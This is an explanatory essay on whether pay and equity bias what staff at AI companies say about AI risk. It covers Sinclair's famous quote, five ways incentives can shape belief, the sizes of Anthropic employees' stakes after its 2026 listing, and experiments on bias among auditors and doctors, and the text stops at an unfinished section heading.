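# How pay, equity and commercial interest shape what people at AI companies believe about risk

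## What is the claim that pay shapes belief?

The American novelist Upton Sinclair (1878–1968) gave the best-known statement of the claim that pay shapes belief. He used to tell audiences in California, "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..." The claim matters for artificial intelligence because much of what the public hears about the technology's dangers and benefits comes from people who make their living from it. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), pay many of their staff partly in shares, and the holdings can be very large. The same staff, along with the executives and investors, make risk claims, meaning public statements about how likely or how severe harm from AI is. It is fair to ask whether their stakes distort those statements, but Sinclair's sentence is imprecise because people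 use it to mean at least five different things, some of which could be true of a company while others are false.

### Where the sentence comes from

Sinclair became famous for *The Jungle*, a 1906 novel about the Chicago meatpacking plants, and was a Socialist for most of his adult life. In 1933 he registered as a Democrat, and the next year he ran for governor on a plan called End Poverty in California, or EPIC. Its central proposal, according to Gregory (1994), an introduction to a reprint of Sinclair's campaign memoir, was a network of cooperative colonies for the state's 700,000 unemployed. The colonies would use idle factories and vacant farmland, which the state would take by eminent domain or confiscatory taxes. The plan also had milder parts, such as a pension of $50 a month for the elderly and disabled.

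The big California newspapers mostly left Sinclair alone until he won the Democratic primary in August 1934, and then they attacked him. The Los Angeles Times ran a photograph of tramps on a freight car who were supposedly coming to live off EPIC. The picture was a still from a Warner Bros. film, according to KCET's *The Socialist Who Won a Democratic Primary*. Sinclair lost in November by 879,537 votes to 1,138,620. He used the salary sentence to explain why the state's editors and publishers would not take his pensions and other reforms seriously.

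The attribution is sound. Ralph Keyes, who wrote the reference book *The Quote Verifier*, had looked for the sentence in Sinclair's work without success and doubted that it was his. Keyes (2009), in *Ambivalence About Google*, reports that a search of scanned books then found it in a work of 1935. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole traced it slightly further back. O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, a posting to a mailing list on American English, gives the text from the San Francisco Chronicle of 11 December 1934, five weeks after the election, and Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* has identical wording from the Oakland Tribune of the same day. Both papers were serialising the memoir. Sinclair introduces the line with "I used to say to our audiences", so he was recalling something he had said while campaigning, and the date on which he first said it is unknown.

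The sentence appears in chapter 20 of Sinclair's *I, candidate for governor* (1935), according to the quotation collection WIST (2020). The book was out by 16 January 1935, when a newspaper review, *Why Sinclair Was Beaten* (1935), recommended it. Later writers have sometimes credited the sentence to the journalist H. L. Mencken, but Quote Investigator found no support for this. The economist Paul Krugman credited Mencken in 1995 and replaced "salary" with "income". "Income" fits AI companies well, since salary is often the smaller part of what their people stand to gain.

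The idea is older than Sinclair's remark. Quote Investigator cites the populist politician William Jennings Bryan, who said in 1893 that it was useless to argue with a man whose opinion rests on a financial interest, and that "the only way to deal with him is to outvote him." In a 1922 dialogue by the English author C. E. M. Joad, a character complains that a parson will not "admit" an agnostic's arguments because his salary depends on resisting them. Joad's "admit" differs from Sinclair's "understand" because the parson may understand an argument that he will not admit.

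### Five things the sentence can mean

Read literally, the sentence describes a failure to understand. Much of what happened to Sinclair in 1934 involved no such failure. Whoever passed off a film still as news presumably knew what it was. In *Depression Island*, a stage comedy that Sinclair wrote for the campaign, a castaway named Crunk wins ownership of the island, starts a newspaper and hires another castaway, Abie, to write editorials proclaiming that God ordained the social system. Hub Events Notes' *I, Candidate for Governor* (2015) includes the scene among its extracts from the memoir. Abie, who later founds a party to vote Crunk's power away, hardly believes his own editorials. This is strategic misreporting, which means saying what serves one's interest while believing something else.

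Sinclair's words describe motivated belief, which is sincere but shaped by what the holder would like to be true. An engineer who would lose a great deal if her company paused its work might look hard for flaws in every argument for pausing, accept arguments for continuing with little scrutiny, and sincerely believe the conclusion she reached.

Staff at an AI company can also be less worried about risk than outsiders with the same training even if no one has changed their mind. People who think the work is reckless may turn down job offers, or join and quit within a year, leaving behind colleagues who are less worried. This is selection, a difference in belief between groups that comes from who joins, stays and leaves.

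The information people get at work can also shape their beliefs. Staff eat lunch with colleagues who share the company's outlook, read its internal documents and hear its answers to critics more often than they hear the critics. Pay draws them to the company, but it need not affect their reasoning after that; an unpaid visitor who spent two years there might form the same opinions. Staff also see unreleased models and test results that outsiders don't, so their information, though one-sided, could make them better judges of some questions.

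Silence is the last of the five. The Hollywood studios also opposed Sinclair and, according to KCET, took involuntary "contributions" from their employees for the campaign against him. A studio carpenter who favoured Sinclair had good reason to keep quiet about it, but no reason to change his mind. He wouldn't have had to say anything false, yet anyone who judged opinion at the studio by what employees said aloud would have got it wrong.

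The table shows how expectations differ between these possibilities for someone whose stake gains value when the public feels reassured about AI. The directions reverse for someone who profits from alarm.

| Meaning | Private statements | People who leave | People whose stake changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic misreporting | More worried than the public ones | Sound more worried in public soon after their stake ends | Public statements follow the stake quickly; private ones stay put |
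| Motivated belief | Match the public ones | Stay reassured while they hold shares; may grow worried slowly after selling | Sincere belief drifts towards what the new stake favours |
| Selection | Match the public ones | Held their dissenting view before they left, and keep it | No individual's view moves; the staff average moves as people join and quit |
| One-sided information | Match the public ones | Change gradually as they hear other arguments, with or without shares | No change while the person works in the same place |
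| Silence | Include worries missing from the public ones | Add what they had left out, once they feel free to speak | Speak up less as the stake grows and more as it shrinks; views stay put |

Private statements can distinguish strategic misreporting and silence from the other explanations, but they can't distinguish motivated belief from one-sided information, because in both cases people say the same things in private as in public. Unusual cases are more informative. If an employee sells all her shares but keeps her job, her opinions should drift somewhat under motivated belief and stay the same under one-sided information. If she quits but keeps her shares, they should drift only if one-sided information was the cause.

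The five are usually hard to separate in real careers, because several can affect the same person. A change in belief can also cause a change in financial stake, as when someone becomes frightened of the technology and sells their equity or resigns. People who leave are also an unusual sample of staff, since disagreement is one reason people leave.

### How shares pay

Sinclair's editors earned salaries, which stop when a person leaves the job. Equity can be kept after leaving, and the last two columns of the table depend on that difference.

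Equity is ownership of part of a company. If a company has 100 million shares and an engineer holds 10,000, she owns one ten-thousandth of it. When investors value the company at $1 billion, each share is worth $10 and her holding is worth $100,000. If they later value it at $20 billion, her holding is worth $2 million, though she has done nothing more to earn it. In practice her gain would be smaller, because companies usually issue new shares as they grow, which shrinks each holder's fraction. Some staff instead receive options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. An option to buy at $10 yields a gain of $190 when the share is worth $200, but is not worth exercising when the share is worth $8.

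Employees rarely get all their equity at once. It vests, meaning it becomes theirs, over time. On a common four-year schedule, nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the grant does, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly. If our engineer resigns after two years, she normally keeps 5,000 shares and forfeits the other 5,000. Unvested equity therefore gives employees a reason to stay and to avoid getting fired.

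Staff also can't always turn their shares into cash. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and the company usually restricts who may buy them, so an employee can be a millionaire on paper and still struggle to buy a house. One way to sell is a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff may sell some of their shares, typically to investors or back to the company, at a set price and up to a limit. The other main way is an initial public offering, in which a company sells shares to the general public for the first time and lists them on an exchange. Staff generally have to wait, often about six months, after the listing before they can sell. They can then usually sell at the market price, subject to insider-trading rules, but that price can fall within minutes of bad news about the company.

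People can leave a company without giving up their financial stake in it. A former employee who keeps her vested shares still gains if the company succeeds. A current employee who has sold most of her shares in a tender offer may have less at stake than that former employee, at least until her next grant. Founders and investors may have more at stake than anyone on the payroll, even if they draw no salary.

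### A motive does not refute a belief

Suppose an AI executive says her company's new model is safe, and she will be much richer if people believe her. The model may still be safe, since that depends on facts about the model and not on her wealth. Rejecting a claim because of who gains from it is a mistake that logicians class as a form of *ad hominem* argument, which targets the speaker instead of what the speaker said.

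Sinclair made this mistake himself. Gregory quotes him assuring audiences that production for use, his scheme for putting the unemployed to work making goods for one another, was as obvious as arithmetic: "Who but a lunatic - or a hireling - would question it?" According to Gregory, both orthodox Socialists and mainstream economists denounced the scheme's colonies as unworkable. It is hard to see who would have been paying the Socialists to say so. Sinclair could no doubt have found them another motive, since he had just deserted their party. But almost anyone who takes part in a public quarrel has something to gain from it, so finding a motive does not help to tell which opponents are wrong. Slate's *L.A. Weekly’s New Owners Fired the Staff in Favor of Unpaid Contributors* (2017) finds the same habit in *The Brass Check*, his 1919 attack on the American press, where he seems to treat each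 newspaper's refusal to print one of his letters as a deliberate blow against the working class.

Sinclair knew of a more charitable explanation. In *Merriam-Sinclair Battle Outstanding*, an article from the 1934 campaign, he wrote that a man's attitude to the Depression depended only on whether he believed that private industry was coming back. Someone who did would be willing to wait and patch things up. People can disagree about the future of the economy in this way without their salaries influencing them.

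The objection is correct as far as it goes. The reply is that people seldom have the facts about the model in front of them. They have the executive's word, and a motive bears on how much her word is worth. A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different. In the notation of probability, the listener's odds that the model is safe should be multiplied by

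P(she says "safe" | it is safe) ÷ P(she says "safe" | it is not safe).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A disinterested inspector calls 80% of safe models safe, and 20% of unsafe ones. The inspector is therefore four times as likely to say "safe" about a safe model as about an unsafe one, and hearing it should raise the listener's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 80%. The executive calls 95% of safe models safe, but also 80% of unsafe ones. Her ratio is about 1.2, so her assurance is weak evidence of safety and should raise the listener's confidence only to about 54%. Her warning would deserve as much weight as the inspector's, because she calls 20% of unsafe models unsafe but only 5% of safe ones, a ratio of 4. This is why people take statements against interest seriously, provided they have judged correctly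 which statements go against the speaker's interest. With AI companies that is disputed, because talk of danger may also make them money.

The same reasoning also applies when nobody is dishonest or self-deceived. If a company hires only people who already think its work is safe, an outsider learns little more from the agreement of a thousand employees than from the agreement of ten. The outsider also learns almost nothing from an absence of warnings if staff would keep quiet whatever they saw.

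How much to discount a claim for its author's financial interest also depends on the kind of claim. When a company publishes an experiment that others can check by repeating it, the authors' shareholdings soon stop mattering. They matter more for forecasts that rest on private judgement or unreleased results, as many risk claims do.

Pay and other interests can shape belief on every side of the debate, not only among people who play the danger down. A researcher at a charity that exists to reduce AI risk would need a new job if donors decided the risk was negligible. An academic who has spent ten years calling the technology overrated has a reputation tied to its failure. A venture capitalist who calls worried people hysterical may own shares in the firms that regulation would slow. Sinclair himself was running for governor when he first used his sentence, and he had a book coming out when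 he printed it. These stakes differ enormously in size, and a modest charity salary is a much smaller stake than shares worth millions. Readers should therefore discount a speaker's view according to the size and direction of the stake, whichever side the speaker is on.

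## How much money do people at AI companies have at stake?

Outsiders who wanted to discount a risk claim by the speaker's financial stake used to have little information about the size of that stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and Google DeepMind was one division of a much larger firm. That changed for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. A company that offers shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, and Anthropic's included the amount of equity it had promised to its staff.

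### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) cited CNBC estimates that the company's 5,300 employees held $232 billion in total, or about $44 million each, and that at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more.

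NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* shows how the $232 billion was calculated. On 30 September, options were outstanding on 1.77 billion shares, along with 1.03 billion restricted stock units (RSUs), which become shares once an employee meets certain conditions, usually a period of service. That makes 2.8 billion shares, worth $232.5 billion at $83 each. The estimate doesn't subtract the average of $2.91 a share that option holders must pay to exercise their options, but doing so would lower the total by only about $5 billion.

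The $232 billion total leaves out nearly all the wealth of Anthropic's seven founders. Expansión's *La salida a bolsa de Anthropic generará nuevos multimillonarios* (2026) states that the CNBC calculation excluded them, and the share counts support this. Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, about 1.7 billion in all. At $83 a share, that is roughly $20 billion each and $141 billion together, 80% of which they have pledged to give away. The founders own most of these shares outright, whereas the total counts only options and RSUs. The total may include a few of the founders' awards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each received about 2.7 million options and RSUs in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but these would change the total by well under 1%.

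The $44 million figure is rough for other reasons too. The total excludes shares that staff acquired by exercising options earlier, and it probably includes awards held by former staff and contractors, who are not in the headcount of 5,300. Staff could also still lose much of the money by leaving. *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that option holders had $119 billion of paper gains at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The RSUs counted in the total had not yet met their service condition when trading began. Together, these figures imply that staff had yet to earn roughly three-fifths of the $232 billion.

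The mean is misleading mainly because a few hundred people pull it upwards. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million, about 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, and 5,100 held more than $1 million. Since 2,800 is just over half of the 5,300 employees, the median employee probably holds not much more than $10 million, about a quarter of the mean.

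Sacra, a research firm, made a much lower estimate of about 2,800 current and former employees with $1 million or more. Part of the gap is because Sacra counted only vested equity, at a valuation of $1.35 trillion. Both firms relied on models because Anthropic did not disclose most individuals' holdings. Reuters could not verify either estimate.

Much of the difference in employees' stakes comes from when they joined. Anthropic options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 averaged $1.30. According to Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vested. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its September 2026 workforce joined later,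 at higher prices.

Salaries are small by comparison. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage calendars and process expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity. If that person had received options on $50,000 of stock (an invented figure), at Weinberg's rate of growth they would now cover about $3.3 million of stock, or about 20 years of salary. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, earned $706,250 in salary in 2025. The 14 million options he received in 2024 would yield about $1.1 billion before tax at the listing price, or about 1,600 years of that salary.

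### When they can sell

Anthropic relaxed the lock-up, the usual wait of several months before staff can sell newly listed shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results in early 2027.

After that the rules become stricter than at most technology companies. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most staff will have to sell through a 10b5-1 plan, named after a rule against insider trading, in which they commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. Employees can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each quarter's results, and many must then wait 60 days before their first sale. Someone who becomes worried about the company just after a window closes could wait nearly five months to sell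 a share. The delay also makes sales hard to interpret, because a sale in the summer of 2027 may reflect what the seller thought in the spring.

The founders have a longer lock-up, which lasts for a year or until Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, whichever comes first, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They may, however, transfer up to 29% of their holdings about six months after the listing. Despite the lock-up, Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the banks running the offering the day after trading began, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports. That was about 1.4% of what each of them held.

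The share price has been volatile, opening at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closing at $97.17. On 24 November, the fourth day, it fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). At that closing price, the 2.8 billion shares in the staff total were worth about $43 billion less than at the first day's close. Some reports that week put the company's value near $1 trillion, which makes the fall look worse than it was. That figure apparently excludes options, RSUs and other shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, which the $1.5 trillion figure includes.

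Anthropic staff had some chances to sell shares before the listing. In 2025 the company offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone with two years' service, to a maximum of $2 million a person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a tender offer in April 2026, shareholders, including current and former staff, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

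Anyone who sold in April received less than a third of the November price. The largest fortunes will therefore tend to belong to people who turned down chances to sell, and some of them presumably did so because they had great confidence in the company. If the richest staff turn out to be more optimistic than their colleagues, the optimism may have come before the wealth. (Confidence that a company will make money is also different from confidence that its technology is safe, and plenty of people at Anthropic have the first without the second.)

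### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had not gone public when Anthropic did. In December 2025, Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* reported that OpenAI might file for an IPO as early as the second half of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. On 24 November 2026, The Straits Times still described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to go public.

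Outsiders know more about how much stock OpenAI grants each year than about how much its staff have accumulated. In 2025, the company had roughly 4,000 employees, and their stock pay averaged $1.5 million each. That was about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Leaders such as Greg Brockman, the company's president, hold far more than the average employee.

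This $1.5 million is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $44 million. The first is an accounting expense, generally based on what stock awards were worth when granted, while the second is the value of several years of grants at today's price. Anthropic's stock-pay expense for 2025 was only $1.2 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That expense left out RSUs because they could not vest until the company listed. The share price also rose several times over after that. Anthropic's accounts therefore greatly understated its staff's stake, and the same may well be true of OpenAI's.

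OpenAI's staff have been able to turn a good deal of their equity into cash. In October 2025 current and former employees who had held their shares for at least two years sold $6.6 billion worth to a group of investors, as hirado.hu's *A ChatGPT-t fejlesztő OpenAI lett a világ legértékesebb magánvállalata* (2025) reports. OpenAI had authorised sales of $10.3 billion. Analysts took the shortfall as a sign of confidence in the company, and they may be right, but some holders may have wanted to put off a tax bill. Later decisions about safety won't affect the money that sellers have already received.

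Google DeepMind and Meta are different because their employees receive publicly traded shares. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and its researchers can generally sell Alphabet shares soon after they vest. The price of those shares also depends heavily on advertising, cloud computing and YouTube. As an invented example, if investors attribute a fifth of Alphabet's value to frontier AI and a pause cuts that part by 30%, Alphabet's share price falls by 6%. Anthropic employees would be more exposed to a pause because their company has no advertising business to offset the loss.

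In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. Such a package can tie a researcher to Meta even if the company's share price barely reacts to AI news, because losing the job before the package vests is very expensive.

### What makes a stake matter

A $10 million stake matters much more to an engineer who has little else than to a founder with $20 billion. For many Anthropic employees, the shares must be most of what they own. An employee with $10 million in shares and $1 million saved from her salary, which would be a lot to save in two or three years in San Francisco, has 91% of her wealth in one company. Her salary and unvested equity also depend on that company. Financial advisers generally consider having so much in one company reckless, but a lock-up can make it unavoidable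 for a while.

An employee who can sell or hedge her shares can protect herself from a decision that she thinks is right but that would lower their value. Hedging means buying a contract that pays out if the share price falls, and companies commonly forbid their staff to do it. Debt makes a fall in the share price harder to bear if a lender is relying on the shares. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* reports that some Anthropic employees began buying homes months before the listing, with their expected shareholdings as financial backing.

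These stakes would bias views of safety only if safety decisions affected the share price, and there is little evidence that they do. On the morning of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The shares opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have thought that pacing would cost little, or they may not have believed him. The promise was also hardly new, since he had called for a slowdown in September. The later fall in the share price is equally weak evidence about the effect of safety decisions, because technology shares were dropping across the market.

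Anthropic's valuation and prospectus give better reasons to expect a real pause to be expensive. On 24 November, Anthropic was valued at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, which makes sense only if investors expect those sales to grow enormously. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. If investors read the prospectus the same way, they would see a pause by Anthropic alone as handing the market to OpenAI.

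A slowdown that bound every company would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders less than a pause by Anthropic alone. Weinberg reports that some early Anthropic employees signed a petition in July asking the US government to lead such an effort. They could sincerely want it and still find it easier to support than a unilateral pause.

Equity also gives staff a reason to favour cheap precautions that prevent a scandal, since a disaster traced to Claude would lower the value of their shares. The conflict arises when a precaution costs a lot now and the harm it prevents is distant, uncertain or likely to fall on other people.

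### An invented example

Suppose an engineer has $10 million in vested shares and $1 million in other savings. Her company is considering pausing training for safety reasons, and everyone expects the pause to cut its valuation by 30%. The first row of the table shows her position, and the other rows show how it would change if she had already sold some of her shares at the current price. All the numbers are invented and exclude taxes.

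| Shares already sold | Shares left | Other savings | Loss from the pause | Part of her wealth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1 million | $3 million | 27% |
| 10% | $9 million | $2 million | $2.7 million | 25% |
| 45% | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $1.65 million | 15% |
| 90% | $1 million | $10 million | $0.3 million | 3% |

Selling everything that Anthropic's rules allow would move her to the second row on the first day of trading and to the third in early 2027, nearly halving her exposure within months. A 30% fall is also plausible, since Anthropic's shares fell 32% between their opening price and their low on the fourth day of trading, without a pause.

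The employee with the most money at stake may not be the one who would feel a loss most. Someone who lost 27% of her wealth and still had $8 million would never need to work again. A colleague with $400,000 in shares and $40,000 in savings who also lost 27% would lose about $120,000, which might have been the deposit on a flat.

Her $3 million also gives her little reason to lie about her views. If speaking up in favour of the pause raised the chance of it by one in ten thousand, the expected cost to her would be $300. But she would lose the whole $3 million if the argument for pausing turned out to be right and the company acted on it. She therefore has a strong reason to hope that the argument is wrong, and all the conditions for motivated belief are present.

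If an employee has $5 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 2% chance that speaking out would get her fired, the expected cost of speaking out is $100,000, and silence starts to look sensible. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would be giving up, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

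A founder with $20 billion would lose $6 billion in the same fall. The seven founders also control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, so unlike the engineer, they have significant influence over what the company does.

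## Do payments bias auditors, doctors and advisers without their knowing?

The engineer with $10 million in shares has a financial reason to hope that the argument for pausing is wrong. It is hard to test whether such hopes change beliefs at an AI company, because nobody can yet say which beliefs are correct and outsiders see little of the evidence. Researchers have had more success studying older professions. Auditors check the accounts of the companies that pay them, doctors accept lunches from the makers of drugs they prescribe, and financial advisers earn commissions on the funds they recommend. Researchers can sometimes find out what such people privately believe by paying them to be accurate or by looking at what they do with their own money.

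### Auditors and the companies that hire them

An auditor is supposed to protect investors by checking a company's accounts, but the company hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, described this problem without accusing auditors of corruption. A run of accounting scandals followed, and in 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which raised criminal penalties for fraud.

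Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that the main problem was unconscious bias, not fraud. Bookkeeping often calls for judgement, and an honest auditor with close ties to a client can favour the client without meaning to. Penalties do little about a bias that the auditor doesn't know she has. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, their testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Bazerman and Loewenstein dismissed better training and stronger sanctions and said that the only solution was to eliminate the conflicts of interest.

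According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, the 2002 article was based on 139 auditors' answers to five short cases. These are almost certainly the same auditors as in the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence.

The auditors worked for one of the four largest accounting firms and had five years' experience on average. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as whether a company should record some revenue now or later. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who might put money into it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the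 time, against 21% for those working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. The auditors also gave their own view of the right accounting. Those views differed in the same direction, but according to the paper the difference was not statistically significant.

A difference of eight percentage points is modest, but the auditors had reasons to be on their guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The experiment can't show whether they believed their verdicts. The cases were hypothetical and nobody earned anything for being right, so an auditor may have approved the accounts because the role seemed to require it.

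### Paying people to be accurate

To measure private beliefs, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, this time with members of the public, mostly in their twenties. The first put 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a fictitious company called E-Settle. The buyer and seller each said publicly what the company was worth, each agent endorsed or revised their client's figure, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

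Each agent also wrote a private appraisal that only the experimenter would see, and was told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued E-Settle at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3. An agent who had argued for a high price on the seller's behalf without believing it should therefore have given her real estimate in private.

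The table shows the private appraisals in both E-Settle experiments and the agents' answers when asked how much their role had changed their figure. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Seller's agents | Buyer's agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: private appraisal | 17.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| First experiment: effect they thought their role had | +0.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second experiment: private appraisal | 16.5 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
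| Second experiment: effect they thought their role had | +1.1 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

In the first experiment, the average appraisal on each side fell outside the range that earned the bonus. This is good evidence that the agents' beliefs had changed, since these appraisals lost them money and only the experimenter was left for them to impress.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that money changed the belief. The researchers paid some agents a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a share of their side's gains, and the rest received $3 plus whatever the buyer or seller chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. The bias in private appraisals did not differ significantly between these schemes, and agents on the flat fee favoured their side even though they gained nothing by doing so.

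In the second experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received $9 and the researchers varied how well agents knew the person they worked for. Some agents chatted with that person for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies, while others never met them. The chat made no significant difference either.

Moore and colleagues concluded that being answerable to someone with a known preference influenced private belief more than money did. They suggest that someone paid to argue for one side can tell himself he did it for the money, so he does not need to believe it. Someone who argued out of loyalty lacks that excuse and may come to believe the position he argued for.

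This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish that money doesn't matter. It divided 56 agents among six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, so only a very large effect of pay would have shown up. The sums were also tiny. A seller's agent who shared in the gains earned only $4 more from a sale at $18 million than from one at $10 million. The experiment therefore doesn't show that $10 million in shares would have no effect.

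The agents may not have wanted E-Settle to be worth a particular amount. Their private appraisals tended to follow their own side's valuation, which they had seen, though the effect of role remained after the researchers allowed for this. A seller's agent who had spent time on the case for a high price could have remembered more reasons for one. Moore and colleagues favour an explanation along these lines. If they are right, one-sided attention changed the agents' beliefs, without much wishful thinking.

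### Seeing bias in other people

The table also shows that the agents admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated it. In the first experiment, they thought their roles had pushed the two sides about $1 million apart, but the actual difference was nearly eight times that. In the second, 57% of agents bet that their appraisal was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of appraisals were.

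In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call it "moral seduction" when professionals gradually become compromised without noticing.

Doctors are the best-known example of people seeing bias in others more readily than in themselves. Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 117 junior doctors in a university hospital's internal medicine programme, and 105 replied. Of these, 61% said contact with drug companies did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were unaffected. American Medical News' *Drawing an ethical line* (2006) reports a similar pattern among 217 obstetricians and gynaecologists. About a third said free samples influenced prescribing, and they thought other doctors were more likely to be swayed than they were.

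Such surveys don't prove that doctors are unaware of their own bias, though writers often cite them as proof. If the 39% of Steinman's doctors who did not claim to be immune were influenced and the other 61% were not, then every doctor who said "some of my colleagues, but not me" was right about both. To prove any doctor wrong, researchers would have to compare her answer with what she prescribed, much as Moore and colleagues compared each agent's answer with her appraisal.

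Another result in Steinman's survey fits poorly with the idea that people come to approve of whatever benefits them. Thirteen doctors considered it inappropriate to accept lunches from drug companies at conferences, and eighteen thought the same of pens, yet all of them had accepted these gifts. The gifts may have influenced their prescribing, but these doctors had not come to approve of accepting them.

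Loewenstein heard doctors object to a hospital's new policy on conflicts of interest. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he wondered whether their objections would sound as ridiculous if they seemed to be about a different field. To test this, he and his colleagues disguised such policies and found that doctors judged strict rules more harshly when the rules covered their own profession. Financial planners showed the same bias more strongly. This experiment avoids the weakness in the surveys because each group judged much the same rules, with only the profession changed.

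### Gifts to doctors

People who accept a gift may first need to persuade themselves that they deserve it. A former president of a medical students' association told a committee on conflicts of interest that drug companies exploit this. Trainee doctors are exhausted and deep in debt, he said, so they feel they have earned the small comforts the companies offer.

Sah and Loewenstein, in *Because I'm Worth It*, tested the idea on 301 junior doctors in paediatrics and family medicine, who thought they were answering a survey about quality of life. The researchers randomly assigned 60 of them to answer questions about gifts from industry first. Another 120 began with questions about their long hours, lack of sleep, low salaries and debt. The remaining 121 answered those questions too, and then said whether they agreed that stagnant salaries and rising debt justified accepting gifts.

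In the first group, 22% of doctors found gifts acceptable, compared with 48% of those reminded of their sacrifices and 60% of those who also saw the justification. These percentages make the difference look larger than it was. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.86, 3.13 and 3.44 in the three groups.

Only 37.5% of all the doctors agreed with the justification, yet reading it appeared to have the most effect on those who rejected it. Sah and Loewenstein infer from this that the process may not be conscious. That inference is shaky because more doctors agreed with the justification when it came straight after the questions about hardship than when it came at the end of the survey, so the doctors who rejected it in each position were not comparable.

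The experiment measured attitudes to gifts. Nobody received a gift from a drug company, and the researchers did not ask which drugs worked best. The experiment shows how easily people can find an excuse for entering a conflict of interest, which may matter a good deal, but not that the conflict then changes their medical opinions.

Prescribing records show that doctors who see more drug company sales representatives, or accept more meals, payments and samples, tend to prescribe more of those companies' drugs. But payments and prescribing would be correlated even if the payments had no effect. Representatives spend their lunch budgets on doctors who already prescribe the drug heavily or look likely to start, and doctors who think highly of a drug are more willing to give paid talks about it.

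Comparing the same doctor before and after her first lunch with a sales representative helps, but the representative may have invited her because her interest in the product was already growing. A hospital's ban on sales visits offers a better test because individual doctors don't choose when it begins.

Even if payments were proven to affect prescribing, they might not have changed doctors' beliefs. A lunch might convince a doctor that the drug is better, but it might also just remind her that the drug exists or make her feel she owes someone a favour. Free samples can increase prescribing without changing her opinion, because a patient who does well on a sample has little reason to switch.

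### When an adviser learns about the commission

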